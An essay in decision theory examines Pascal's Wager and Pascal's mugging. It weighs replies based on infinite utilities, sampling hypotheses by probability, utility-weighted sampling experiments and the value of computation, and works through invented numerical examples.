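Let Z be an ordinary day. Salvation compared with a good meal has an infinite ratio. Compared with certain salvation, a coin toss between salvation and an ordinary day has a ratio of 1/2, and salvation plus a dollar has a ratio of 1. So earthly goods add nothing to heaven, as Pascal believed, but a better chance of heaven is worth more. Hájek argued that no version of the Wager could have both features, and Bartha replies that this is true only if each outcome must have a single utility.

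Even people who doubt that a higher chance of an infinite reward is better than a lower one may have to act as if it is. *Life after death for Pascal’s Wager?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, recounts an argument for this by the philosopher Amanda Askell. Suppose you are only 1 percent confident that the higher chance is better, and 99 percent confident that the two are equally good. The view that they are equally good gives you no reason to choose either, so your 1 percent confidence in the other view is enough to favor the higher chance.

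Jackson and Rogers reach a similar ranking differently. They assume that nobody can feel infinite happiness in a single moment, so an infinite heaven must be finite happiness that goes on for ever. For each worldview, they multiply its probability by the happiness or suffering per year under that worldview. They then compare the totals by finding the limit of their ratio as the number of years grows.

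In their example, an imaginary man called Peter chooses among eight worldviews, using invented figures. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5 and a simplified Buddhism, whose afterlife lasts 100 trillion years, a probability of 0.1. Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam get 0.03 each and Christianity 0.01, all with endless afterlives. Over a hundred years atheism is easily the best choice, and over 100 trillion years Buddhism is. As the period grows without limit, Islam becomes the best choice, because Peter's figures make its hell twice as bad as the Mormon and Hindu ones. He therefore ends up with a worldview he considers much less probable than atheism or Buddhism, which doesn't fit the usual advice that busy agents should go by what is probable.

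The example also shows that probability decides the matter only when the promised rewards and punishments are equal. Suppose a religion with probability 10⁻⁶ promises a heaven 2,000 times as happy per day as the heaven of a religion with probability 10⁻³. The less likely religion is then twice as good a bet. Jackson and Rogers say that if there is no limit to the happiness a person can feel in a given time, some "super-worldview" could promise enough to win at an extremely low probability. To prevent this, they need a fixed ceiling on happiness per day. Requiring only that each day's happiness be finite isn't enough, because a prophet can always name a larger finite number, just as the mugger can.

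### An hour of prayer

Suppose two religions promise the same heaven and neither threatens hell. One has a probability of 10⁻³ and the other 10⁻⁶, and each demands a lifetime of exclusive commitment. The repair selects the likelier religion, although it is 99.9 percent likely to be false, and does so even if that religion requires poverty and the other requires one feast a year. Jackson likewise says that, on this approach, one ought to wager on the most probable religion with an infinite afterlife, even if it is unlikely in absolute terms.

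One of Hájek's reformulations of the Wager, which Bartha describes, gives every act two numbers, one for earthly value and one for the chance of heaven. It ranks acts by the chance of heaven and uses earthly value only to break ties. Suppose a follower of the likelier religion has a free hour. Praying would rank above doing something worth a million units to his neighbours, even if it raised his chance of heaven by only 10⁻¹⁵.

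| | Earthly value | Chance of heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Pray | 0 | 0.001000000000001 |
| Help the neighbours | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

He should pray even if his help were worth a trillion units. (If helping people also raises his chance of heaven, as many religions teach, he should compare the two increases.) Praying 16 hours a day for fifty years, or 292,000 hours in total, would raise his chance of heaven by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. He should give up every earthly good that doesn't itself improve his chances to gain that increase, though food and sleep would still be worthwhile because they let him keep praying.

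Scarcity does affect how he divides his time between religions. Suppose the likelier religion tolerates other worship after all, and a one-hour rite earns the less likely religion's reward if that religion is true. That hour adds almost 10⁻⁶ to his chance of heaven, about a billion times as much as an hour of prayer.

Damage to his judgement can matter too. Suppose he begins with the less likely religion, and its practices dull his mind so much that he becomes one percentage point less likely ever to take up the likelier one. He has lost a 10⁻⁵ chance of heaven, ten times the chance that the less likely religion offered him. In both cases, though, he is comparing chances of heaven, and the earthly value of his time plays no part.

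Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, counts the effort of revising one's beliefs as a cost. Most people would have to revise far more to become Druids than to become theists, so theism is the better choice if the prudential case for each is about equally strong. With infinite rewards, this cost could decide only exact ties, which must be rare, since even a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ in probability would outweigh it. Jordan himself recommends a Wager with a large finite reward. Costs can then affect the choice even without an exact tie, but a sceptic who assigns theism a low enough probability can decline the Wager.

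The repair also lets the passer-by refuse the stranger's request for 5 units, but only because he has accepted a much more demanding wager. Jackson and Rogers argue that nearly every decision about money might affect one's reward in the afterlife, since giving to the poor matters in most religions. A finite promise, such as 10¹⁵ units, is then negligible beside the effect the payment might have on that reward.

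### Paying every stranger

With finite rewards, running out of money is a real objection. Suppose the passer-by has a policy of paying everyone who makes the stranger's offer, and 10,000 people do. He pays out 50,000 units. The chance that even one of them keeps his word is at most 10⁻⁸, so the probability that he loses the whole sum is at least 0.99999999. His expected gain is still 10,000 × 995, or 9.95 million units. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, says that this makes fanatics easy to swindle, because anyone can get their money by telling a big enough lie.

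A passer-by with a finite budget is sometimes justified in refusing. Each offer is worth 1,000 units in expectation before the price, so he should stop paying when he has a use for his next 5 units that is worth more than that. If he owns only 50,000 units, he may need the last 5 for food. He should also refuse if he could spend the 5 units on something with an expected value of 2,000, because he would give up that expected 2,000 by paying the stranger. But that better use could be another unlikely bet with a large payoff, and a stranger who promises 10¹⁸ units would offer a higher expected value.

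Fraud gives him a better reason, because it lowers the probability that the offer is genuine. Suppose that at first one in a trillion of the people who make this promise can keep it. Word spreads that the passer-by pays, and a thousand times as many frauds turn up, while the number of genuine benefactors stays the same. The probability that a given stranger is genuine falls to about 10⁻¹⁵. The offer is now worth 1 unit, so paying 5 for it loses 4 in expectation. A 200-fold increase in fraud would be enough to wipe out the expected gain. If the passer-by expects other people to hear about his first payment, he should count the later frauds against making it.

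The size of the promise is also a reason to doubt it, since a fraud can promise any amount. Jackson and Rogers argue that credence should fall as fast as the promise grows, which is the reply Pascal needed to Bostrom's mugger. They add that a mugger who asks for your probability before naming his offer gives you another reason to distrust him.

All this makes it reasonable to believe larger promises less, but it does not show that credence falls fast enough to offset their size. Suppose fraud has brought the probability down to 10⁻¹⁵ and the next stranger promises 10¹⁸ units. The offer is again worth 1,000 units unless the extra zeros alone make him at least 200 times less credible. Perhaps they do, but the existence of fraud is not enough to show it. That would take an argument about how often frauds and benefactors make promises of each size.

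Similar suspicions apply to religion, since people pass on the promise of heaven and some of them live on believers' offerings. But merely lowering the probability that the promise is true does not defeat the wager when the promised reward is infinite.

### Long shots that nobody promised

Kaczmarek compares two offers with the same expected value. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children promises to release it if you give her your pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man and pay the warlord. He admits that she could be lying too, so his examples don't separate the effect of low odds from the effect of having to trust someone.

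A case without a promiser separates them. Suppose a researcher can spend 5 units to test a soil sample, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a cure worth 10¹⁵ units. The expected gain is 995, as with the stranger. But nobody chose the size of the prize to get her money, and her known willingness to pay for tests doesn't make cures rarer. If she runs 10,000 tests, she will almost certainly lose 50,000 units, as the passer-by does, but no one will have exploited her.

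A near-certain loss also doesn't show that a policy is foolish. Someone who buys 10,000 of the earlier 5-unit precautions, each against a separate one-in-a-million disaster, also spends 50,000 units. Most of us would call that person prudent, even though there is a 99 percent chance that none of the disasters would have happened without the precautions.

Defenders of the Wager often cite real decisions with this structure. Jordan mentions measures against global warming before the evidence is conclusive, and Jackson and Rogers mention efforts to prevent nuclear war and a risky new treatment for a deadly illness. These are good examples of making a moderate sacrifice for a chance of avoiding disaster. But the chances are far higher than one in a trillion, so a person can support all of these measures and still refuse to test the soil. That person cannot justify the refusal by the risk of fraud,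 though, or by a limited budget unless the 5 units have some other use worth more than 1,000.

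## Examining the most probable hypotheses first

The usual advice to people with little time is to start with the likely possibilities. A doctor who sees a child with a cough thinks of a cold before a tropical parasite. A passer-by who starts with the likely possibilities about a stranger may walk on before considering whether the stranger has vast hidden powers.

### Drawing possible worlds

The most exact version of this idea treats thinking as sampling. An agent imagines a limited number of worlds instead of considering every possible one. It draws each world with a chance equal to its probability, then chooses the action that does best on average in the sample. This average tends towards the true expected utility as the number of draws grows, but with any realistic number, the agent will almost never draw a world in which the stranger is telling the truth, and so will almost never pay.

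Suppose the passer-by draws a million worlds. Since the stranger's promise has a probability of 10⁻¹² of being true, the chance that it is true in at least one of these worlds is about one in a million. Otherwise, paying loses 5 units in every sampled world, so he walks on.

If he does draw the benefactor, one world in his sample of a million contains the reward. He therefore estimates its probability as 10⁻⁶, which is a million times too high, and puts the expected gain from paying at

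10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁵ − 5 ≈ 1 billion units.

So he pays. His estimate is −5 almost every time and about a billion once in a million times. This averages out to 995, the correct figure, but no single sample gives an estimate near it. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the estimates typically stray from their average, is about a million units.

This reply has an advantage over subtracting costs, because the chance of drawing a hypothesis depends on how believable it is, not on the size of the reward it promises. If the stranger promises 10³⁰ units instead of 10¹⁵, the passer-by will still walk on 999,999 times out of a million.

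But the reply doesn't show that walking on is the right choice. If a million people use this method, about one of them will draw the benefactor and pay, having followed the method as faithfully as the rest. With several trillion draws each, most of them would pay. The method is also little use against Pascal's original bet. An agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of 1 percent has an even chance of drawing a world with God in it within 69 draws, and one such world makes the average infinite.

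It is also unclear why the passer-by should sample possibilities at random. The usual reason for sampling is that it is far quicker than exact calculation when a problem has too many variables to add up. That is true of most of life, but here the stranger has already told the passer-by which possibility to consider. Multiplying its probability of 10⁻¹² by the reward of 10¹⁵ takes less effort than imagining even a dozen worlds.

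### Ordinary disasters

Sampling by probability also misses dangers that sensible people guard against, such as the one-in-a-million disaster in the earlier example. Someone who draws a thousand worlds will miss that disaster 99.9 percent of the time, and so will nearly always refuse the 5-unit precaution, even though its expected benefit is well above 5 units.

With ten million draws, he would almost certainly notice the disaster, while his chance of drawing the stranger's reward would still be only one in 100,000. He would buy the precaution and refuse the stranger, which is what most people want. However, he gets both answers only because ten million lies between a million and a trillion. He is effectively ignoring anything much less likely than one in ten million, and that cut-off depends on how fast he can imagine worlds. A slower thinker would not buy the precaution, and nobody can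 imagine ten million outcomes before answering a stranger in the street.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu start from the same difficulty in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018). In one of their examples, riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −10⁹, and nothing else that might happen matters much. The expected loss is about 1,000, but a rider who sampled outcomes in proportion to their probability would need almost 700,000 draws to have an even chance of considering the disaster at all. Lieder and his colleagues conclude that people who handle such risks sensibly must be sampling in some other way.

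### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for this problem. It draws the important possibilities more often than their probabilities warrant. To correct for the excess, it weights each draw by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it.

Suppose the passer-by tosses a coin, imagining the benefactor if it lands heads and a fraud if it lands tails. The benefactor's weight is 10⁻¹² divided by 1/2, or 2 × 10⁻¹², so each head counts as 2,000 units. Each tail counts as −10, the price of 5 multiplied by a weight of 2. If ten tosses give five heads and five tails, his estimate is 995, which is exactly right. With three heads and seven tails, it is 593. He makes the wrong decision about paying only if all ten land tails, which happens about once in a thousand times. If he had drawn ten worlds by probability instead, he would have refused to pay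 in all but about one case in 100 billion.

The coin is better than drawing by probability, but it isn't the best choice. To get the least variable estimate, he should draw each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its payoff, whether gain or loss. Let the ordinary consequences of paying, including the lost 5 units, have stakes of 10 units in total once each is multiplied by its probability. The stranger's reward contributes 1,000 units, so it should take up

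1,000 / (1,000 + 10) ≈ 99 percent

of the draws. If all the ordinary consequences are losses, each draw counts as either 1,010 units for paying or 1,010 against, and the standard deviation of a single draw is 200 units. For a single world drawn by probability, it is a billion.

This reverses the sampling argument. An agent with few draws shouldn't use them all on likely outcomes that hardly affect the sum. If he wants to estimate expected utility well, limited time is a reason to think almost exclusively about the stranger's promise.

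The passer-by can't work out the ideal proportions unless he already knows how much each outcome contributes to the total, and if he knew that, he wouldn't need to sample. A limited agent therefore has to use some shortcut.

### Utility-weighted sampling

Lieder and colleagues propose a shortcut of this kind and argue that people use it. They model an agent who can simulate only one outcome at a time and must decide after a small number of simulations, s. The error in the agent's utility estimates sets an upper bound on its loss from picking the wrong action, so it should keep the expected squared error small. The expected squared error is the sum of the estimate's squared bias and its variance. As s grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/s² but the variance only in proportion to 1/s, so Lieder and colleagues concentrate on the variance.

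Their version of importance sampling divides by the total of the weights, which avoids the need to know the ideal proportions exactly. The least variable estimate then comes from drawing each outcome o with a frequency proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − E[U]|,

the outcome's probability multiplied by the distance between its utility and the action's expected utility. The expected utility is still unknown, but the agent can substitute the average result of similar past decisions or, with nothing else to go on, zero. With zero, the formula becomes probability times size of payoff. Lieder and colleagues call the method utility-weighted sampling.

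If the passer-by can only lose 5 units or gain 10¹⁵, he draws the reward half the time under the exact formula and 99.5 percent of the time under the simplified one. In the precaution case, the simplified formula leads him to draw the disaster about 95 percent of the time. So an agent who samples this way will notice the disaster, but will notice the stranger's promise even more.

To choose between two options with this method, the agent imagines a few outcomes, counts how many favour each option, and picks the option with more. The agent doesn't need to weight the outcomes by probability or extremity, because improbable outcomes already come to mind less often and extreme ones more often.

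In one of the paper's examples, a person can take $1 for certain or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $99 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1. The gamble has the higher expected value, at $9. Someone who imagines two outcomes, drawn in the recommended proportions, and breaks ties at random chooses the gamble 84 percent of the time. If the two outcomes were drawn according to their actual probabilities, the person would choose it only 19 percent of the time, which is how often at least one draw is a win.

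The tally doesn't favour paying for every unlikely reward. Suppose the stranger promised only 10¹² units, making the expected reward 1 unit, while the price stayed at 5. Only a sixth of the outcomes that came to mind would favour paying, and a passer-by who imagined eleven of them would pay less than half a percent of the time. With very little thought, the method gets an agent to do roughly what expected utility recommends, which is to pay when the promised reward is 10¹⁵ units.

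The weakest step in the derivation is concentrating on variance, which makes most sense when s is large, whereas the method is meant for agents who can manage only a few simulations. With a single draw, the estimate can be far too extreme. In a game of Russian roulette, where death counts as −10⁹, one draw almost always produces an estimate of −10⁹, about six times the true expected loss. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because the player still makes the right decision. Similarly, a passer-by whose single draw was the benefactor would value the offer at the full 10¹⁵ units, as if the stranger were certain to deliver them.

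### Tests of the theory

If people sample in this way, extreme events should come to mind too easily and seem more common than they are. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of headaches by 4 percent.

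Most of the extreme events were also rare, so these results might instead arise because people overestimate anything rare. The paper therefore turns to experiments by Christopher Madan and colleagues (2014) in which extreme and moderate outcomes were equally common. Participants repeatedly chose between doors. One door gave a sure 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal chances. Two more doors had the same amounts as losses. For most people, the 40-point outcome of a risky door came to mind before the zero, although both had occurred equally often. Participants took the risky door in 45 percent of choices between gains and 35 percent of choices between losses, while the model predicted 54 and 36 percent.

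The theory also did fairly well on 60 choices between described gambles from a prediction contest. Its mean squared error was about a third that of cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice, but more than twice that of the best models.

The application closest to Pascal's Wager is a lottery. Lieder and colleagues simulated decisions about a $2 Powerball ticket, with a jackpot of at least $40 million and odds worse than one in 175 million. They estimated that the ticket was worth only $1 on average, but the simulated customers bought one 49.7 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to how easily a jackpot comes to mind.

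I doubt that this explains the result. To fit the data, the tested model divides every outcome by the range between the best and worst outcomes in the situation, then adds random noise. The division reflects the limited range of values that nerve cells can signal. In the simulations of described gambles, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 on a scale where the range is 1. A $2 price is then about a twenty-millionth of the range, too small to detect against the noise. A customer who can't tell a small loss from a small gain will buy about half the time, whether or not he thinks of the jackpot.

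The same would probably happen with the stranger. A reward of 10¹⁵ units would have a value of about 1 on this scale, and the price of 5 would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the simulated passer-by would choose almost at random. The mathematical derivation supports giving the stranger's promise most of one's attention, but the experiments support a model with a compressed and noisy scale. The experiments also tested no probability close to 10⁻¹². They are good evidence that extreme outcomes attract attention, but much weaker evidence about what people do, or should do, when the payoff is astronomically large.

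### Learning from a few experiences

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students six choices between gambles. Half read descriptions of the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

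In one problem, the first option paid 32 points with a probability of 0.025 and the second paid 3 points with a probability of 0.25. The first has a slightly higher expected value, 0.8 against 0.75. Of the students who read the description, 64 percent chose the first option, compared with only 12 percent of those who learned from the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students chose as if they gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learned by experience.

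Small samples explain much of this. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its probability predicts. In another problem, an option paid 32 points one time in ten, and 18 of 25 students never saw it pay. When the rare event was a good one, 23 percent of students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that offered it, compared with 58 percent of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent results also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75 percent of the final choices, and the first half 59 percent.

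Researchers have since found a difference between described and experienced risks many times, but they disagree about its cause. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the difference to sampling error, meaning that people hadn't seen the rare event often enough. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain it.

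The students at the buttons are a good model of the agent in the sampling argument, because the machine gave them outcomes in proportion to probability and they couldn't ask to see the extreme ones first. This also helps to reconcile the two sets of findings, since utility-weighted sampling concerns which outcomes people recall or imagine, and nobody can recall an outcome they have never seen. Lieder and colleagues found that the difference between their model of described gambles and their model of learning from experience correctly predicted which group would take more risks in 95 percent of the problems they examined.

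The passer-by reads or hears a description of the stranger's offer, so if he is like the students who read about their gambles, he is more likely to give the promise too much weight than too little. His own experience favors giving it less weight, since he has probably never met anyone who kept such a promise. But he can learn very little about the odds from that experience. Someone might turn down 10,000 such strangers and later learn that all of them were frauds. That record would be nearly certain if one stranger in a trillion were genuine, and 99 percent likely if one in a million were. The passer-by needs to know which of these rates is right, and experience alone will hardly help him decide.

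The same gap occurs outside the laboratory. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that it may contribute to disagreements about vaccines. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after a particular vaccination, while few doctors have ever seen it happen. Parents may give this risk too much weight, but a doctor who judged only by the patients he had seen might ignore it altogether.

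Hertwig and colleagues also use "rare" broadly, for any event with a probability of 0.2 or less. The lowest probability in their experiments was 0.025, which is 25 billion times the probability that the stranger keeps his word.

### When a few draws are enough

There is nevertheless a good argument for deciding after very little thought. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) consider an agent who chooses between two actions, one of which is correct, by sampling possible states of the world in proportion to their probability. Each sample takes time the agent could have spent on another decision. They ask how many samples per decision would earn the most over a long series of choices.

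Suppose that a correct choice earns 1 unit, a mistake costs nothing, acting takes ten seconds, and each draw takes one second. The agent doesn't know how hard a given choice will be, so let the probability that the first action is correct be equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. In 1,000 seconds the agent can expect:

| Draws per choice | Choices made | Share correct | Units earned |
|---|---|---|---|
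| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 91 | 67% | 61 |
| 3 | 77 | 70% | 54 |

Even an agent with unlimited draws would be right only 75 percent of the time, because the outcomes are uncertain. The first draw provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, and two further draws add little. Vul and colleagues find that taking one draw is about the best policy across a wide range of times per draw. If a draw takes as long as acting and mistakes carry no penalty, the agent should just guess.

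This is the best case for considering the probable hypotheses and then stopping. But every mistake in the table loses the same amount, so an agent who misses one unlikely possibility loses at most one correct answer. Suppose instead that the agent loses 100 million units by getting one choice in a million wrong. If the agent gets that choice wrong every time, the average loss is 100 units per choice, far more than the agent earns from all its correct answers.

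Vul and colleagues accept that a handful of draws isn't enough for every purpose. They cite a statistics textbook's advice that 100 samples are often enough for reasonable inferences, but that 2,500 or more may be necessary to avoid discounting rare events. They also expect people to think harder when more depends on the answer, and they tested this using 25 earlier studies of repeated guessing. They used how often participants chose the likelier option to estimate how many draws each group was making. The estimates tended to be higher in studies with more money at stake (a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales). The studies differed in many other ways, so the stakes may not be the only cause, but people do seem to adjust their effort to the stakes.

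### From behaviour to a norm

Like Simon's observations of chess players, these experiments can't show what the passer-by ought to do. If people overweight rare events in one setting and underweight them in another, they can't be right in both unless the correct weights differ between the settings.

Psychology can still contribute facts about memory and attention that show which methods of thinking people can use, and it would be pointless to recommend a method that no one can follow. Icard describes the results of this kind of research as conditional. Given an account of what counts as success for an agent and of what the agent can do, one can work out the best way for it to proceed. Experiments can show what the agent can do, but the account of success has to come from elsewhere.

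People can also fall short of a standard that already takes their limits into account. In his dissertation, *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) compares human choices between risky options with the best strategies available to someone with limited time and computing power. He estimates that people on average do at most 88 percent as well as they could. If so, the fact that most people would walk past the stranger doesn't show that walking past is the best use of their limited minds.

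Utility-weighted sampling is derived as a way to estimate expected utility accurately, so anyone who uses it to defend attention to extreme outcomes has already accepted the standard the Wager relies on. But the sampling argument for ignoring the stranger relies on the same standard. Its samples are meant to approximate expected utility, and in this case they do so badly. To defend the passer-by's refusal, one would have to reject that standard or show that he has no better way to approximate expected utility.

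### When probability gives the right order

Starting with the most probable hypothesis is often the most efficient policy. Suppose you have lost your keys, and there is a 0.6 probability that they are in your coat, 0.3 that they are in the car, and 0.1 that they are at the office. Each place takes five minutes to search. If you search from the most likely place to the least likely, you will find the keys after 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 12.5 minutes in the reverse order.

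Now suppose the coat is most likely at a friend's house, which takes an hour to search. If you start there, the search takes an average of 62.5 minutes. If you look in the car first, then at the office, and then at your friend's house, the average falls to 44.5 minutes. The best order runs from the highest to the lowest probability divided by search time, which is 0.06 per minute for the car, 0.02 for the office and 0.01 for the friend's house.

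The keys are worth the same wherever they turn up, but some hypotheses can matter more than others if true. A patient's symptoms might have a 99 percent chance of coming from a minor illness, where treatment would save 2 units of discomfort, and a 1 percent chance of coming from a dangerous one, where treatment would save 10,000. If the tests cost the same, the doctor should test for the dangerous illness first, because that test has an expected value of about 100 units, compared with about 2 for the other.

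When time may run out, a reasonable rule is therefore to rank hypotheses by

(probability × stakes) / cost of examining,

where the stakes are what the agent would lose by failing to consider a hypothesis that is true. (Whether even the first hypothesis on the list is worth examining depends on the value of computation.) If the stakes and the costs of examination are about the same for every hypothesis, they make no difference to the ranking, and probability alone gives the right order. They needn't be exactly equal. A hypothesis that is a thousand times as probable as another should still come first unless the other has more than a thousand times as much at stake for each unit of effort.

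Many everyday problems meet this condition, which may be why the advice to start with what is likely seems obviously sound. The stranger's offer does not meet it. The fraud hypothesis is a trillion times as probable as the benefactor hypothesis, but it has only 5 units at stake, against 10¹⁵. If both take the same effort to examine, the fraud hypothesis scores 5 and the benefactor hypothesis 1,000. The passer-by could still examine fraud first if the benefactor hypothesis took more than 200 times as much effort, but the stranger could reverse that order by raising his offer enough.

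## Whether a remote hypothesis is worth thinking about

The passer-by can use a ranking of hypotheses to decide which questions to ask first, but he may have good reason to ask none of them. Thinking takes time, and if he had a better use for that time than looking into the stranger's story, he could reasonably ignore the story.

### The value of computation

In 1971 I. J. Good returned to the effort that rational rules require, and distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of how an agent should reason about its own reasoning. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) explains that the theory treats each step of thinking as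 an action the agent can choose, and values it by how much it improves the decision that follows, just as statisticians value an observation.

Icard gives the simplest version, in which an agent can either act now or think first. Let δ be what the agent would do without further thought, and π a procedure for thinking and then acting. Then

value of computation = (U(π) − U(δ)) − C(π).

Suppose a traveller is about to take a bus worth 10 units to her. Checking the timetable lowers her payoff by 1 unit and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a train worth 18. The check improves her trip by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units on average, so its net value is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and she should check. If the chance were 10 percent, the net value would be −0.2 and she should get on the bus without checking.

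Thinking has value here only because it might change what the agent does. Cost-free evidence can therefore never make a decision worse in expectation, a result known as Good's principle. Wheeler notes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that when evidence is costly, the agent has to balance the quality of the choice against that cost.

### Looking into the stranger's story

Suppose that 1 unit of investigation always reveals whether the stranger is genuine. The passer-by has three plans:

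| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Walk on | 0 |
| Pay at once | 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ − 5 = 995 |
| Investigate, and pay only if the stranger is genuine | 10⁻¹² × (10¹⁵ − 5) − 1 ≈ 999 |

If he would otherwise walk on, the value of computation is 999 units. If he would otherwise pay, it is 4, because he spends 1 unit and almost certainly saves 5. (The investigator who ended up with 994 in the earlier calculation learned nothing useful and paid anyway.)

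The option to investigate also lowers the reward needed to tempt him. If he has to pay without investigating, the reward must exceed 5 × 10¹² units. If he can investigate first, he pays the 5 units only if the stranger is genuine, so a reward of just over 10¹² units is enough. At 2 × 10¹² units, paying without investigating loses 3 units in expectation, while investigating first gains 1.

If an investigation would reveal the truth but take effort equivalent to k units of reward, the break-even reward is about k/p. This is the same formula as for paying, with the effort in place of the price. A person who uses expected utility to decide what to think about therefore faces the Wager before he has thought about the hypothesis, and a stranger can get his attention by promising a large enough reward.

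If heaven is an infinite reward, as Pascal assumed, even a remote chance that study would lead there outweighs any finite loss from studying. But if acting without thought also has some chance of leading there, as going out for a hamburger does, the formula subtracts ∞ from ∞, and the result is undefined.

### Tests that miss the genuine benefactor

Very few investigations are certain to reveal the truth. Suppose instead that for 1 unit the passer-by can ask for a small miracle. Frauds always fail this test, but some genuine benefactors also fail, perhaps because they refuse to perform on request.

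| Genuine benefactors who fail | Best response to a failure | Expected value with the test | Gain over paying at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | 999 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Refuse | 998 | 3 |
| 1 in 250 | Refuse | 995 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | Pay anyway | 994 | −1 |

If 1 in 100 genuine benefactors would fail the test, a failure lowers the probability that the stranger is genuine to 10⁻¹⁴. The reward is still worth 10 units in expectation, twice the price, so the passer-by should pay regardless of the result and the test is a waste. If the stranger promised 10¹⁸ units, the test would be worth its price only if it missed fewer than 1 in 250,000 genuine benefactors, and a conversation in the street is unlikely to be that reliable.

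So he has good reason not to investigate, but if he maximises expected utility, he should still pay. A useless investigation would not change his probability, and at that probability the offer is worth 995 units. He should refuse without investigating only if the offer was already a bad one, as it would be at a reward of 2 × 10¹² units.

He could also go wrong by judging each step of thought separately. *Search as Computation Allocation* distinguishes the "myopic" value of a computation, which counts only its immediate benefit, from a value that also counts the benefit of later computations it makes possible. Suppose the passer-by can run two independent tests, and 1 in 100 genuine benefactors would fail each one. Running only one test leaves him 1 unit worse off than paying at once. If he runs both and refuses only when the stranger fails both, he misses 1 genuine benefactor in 10,000, and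 the plan is worth about 998 units, 3 more than paying at once.

### Research into religion

*Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies similar reasoning to the original Wager. One objection it considers is that there are too many possible religions, and too much evidence about them, for a human mind to work out the best choice. The writer agrees that the full calculation is infeasible but doesn't see why that should stop us from making what improvements we can. Checking just a few of the religions' factual predictions might show that hypotheses which began with similar probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude.

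The post also considers someone who would rather not commit yet, because he may learn more later and because religious life might blunt his judgement. The writer accepts these as reasons to wait, but says that anyone who waits should allow for the chance of dying first and should use the time for research, whose expected value "would seem to be extraordinarily high".

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agnostic gives one religion a probability of 0.001 and another 0.0005, both promise the same heaven, and he can follow only one. A year of study has a 10 percent chance of reversing the order, leaving the first at 0.0001 and the second at 0.004. Otherwise, the first rises to 0.0011 and the second falls to about 0.0001. Studying before he chooses raises his chance of heaven from 0.001 to 0.00139. A 1 percent risk of dying during the year reduces the gain from 0.00039 to about 0.000376.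 If heaven is worth a billion units, the year of study is worth roughly 376,000 units.

A year of study might not change his mind, since much of the evidence about the major religions has been public for centuries and well-informed people still disagree about it. If the chance of reversing the order were one in a million instead of one in ten, the study would add only about 4 units, while the 1 percent risk of dying before he chose would subtract about 10,000. He should then choose the first religion at once. If he could study while following it and switch later, he would avoid that loss, but he could still spend the time on something worth more than 4 units. If heaven were worth a trillion units, however, those 4 units would become about 4,000. Doubt about whether research will help only lowers the probability that it will, so a large enough reward outweighs that doubt too.

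One commenter on the post says he would turn down the Wager even if a completely trustworthy source told him that the only possibilities were the Catholic God and no god. Comparing religions has little value for someone like him, since it would rarely change what he did. But he doesn't think his refusal is correct. He says he refuses because it is hard to feel that an eternity in hell is much worse than a hundred years there, and he concedes that the Wager is sound by expected utility.

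### Competition between inquiries

People who ignore remote hypotheses often say that there are too many of them. If each investigation leaves less time for the others, pursuing one means giving up the value of the best alternative. Suppose a hundred strangers make the same offer and the passer-by has time to investigate only one. Each investigation is worth 999 units, but choosing it means giving up another worth the same amount, so he has no reason to choose one stranger over another.

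He still has a reason to choose one of the strangers over his newspaper if reading it is worth only 3 units. He can neglect a remote hypothesis on grounds of competition only in favour of something at least as promising, and everyday activities rarely are by this measure. The Overcoming Bias post mentions research into ageing as a possible rival, for people who hope to live until medicine can keep them alive indefinitely. That is a more probable route to a very long life, but it is also a long shot with a huge payoff.

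There may also be no best inquiry. If the passer-by could always find another hypothesis with ten times the expected value, then whichever one he investigated, he should have chosen a different one. This is a serious problem for anyone who maximises unbounded expected utility, but it does not give him a reason to read the newspaper instead of investigating any of them.

Remote hypotheses might also cancel out. For every stranger who rewards payment, there might be an equally likely being who rewards refusal. According to the post, these probabilities are unlikely to stay exactly equal, given how much evidence the world contains. For example, billions of people have come to believe the Christian message, and that may be more likely if the message is true than if a god who punishes Christians is deceiving them. Even if the being who rewards refusal were only 1 percent less likely than the stranger,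 the difference would be worth 10 units at a reward of 10¹⁵, enough to justify paying 5.

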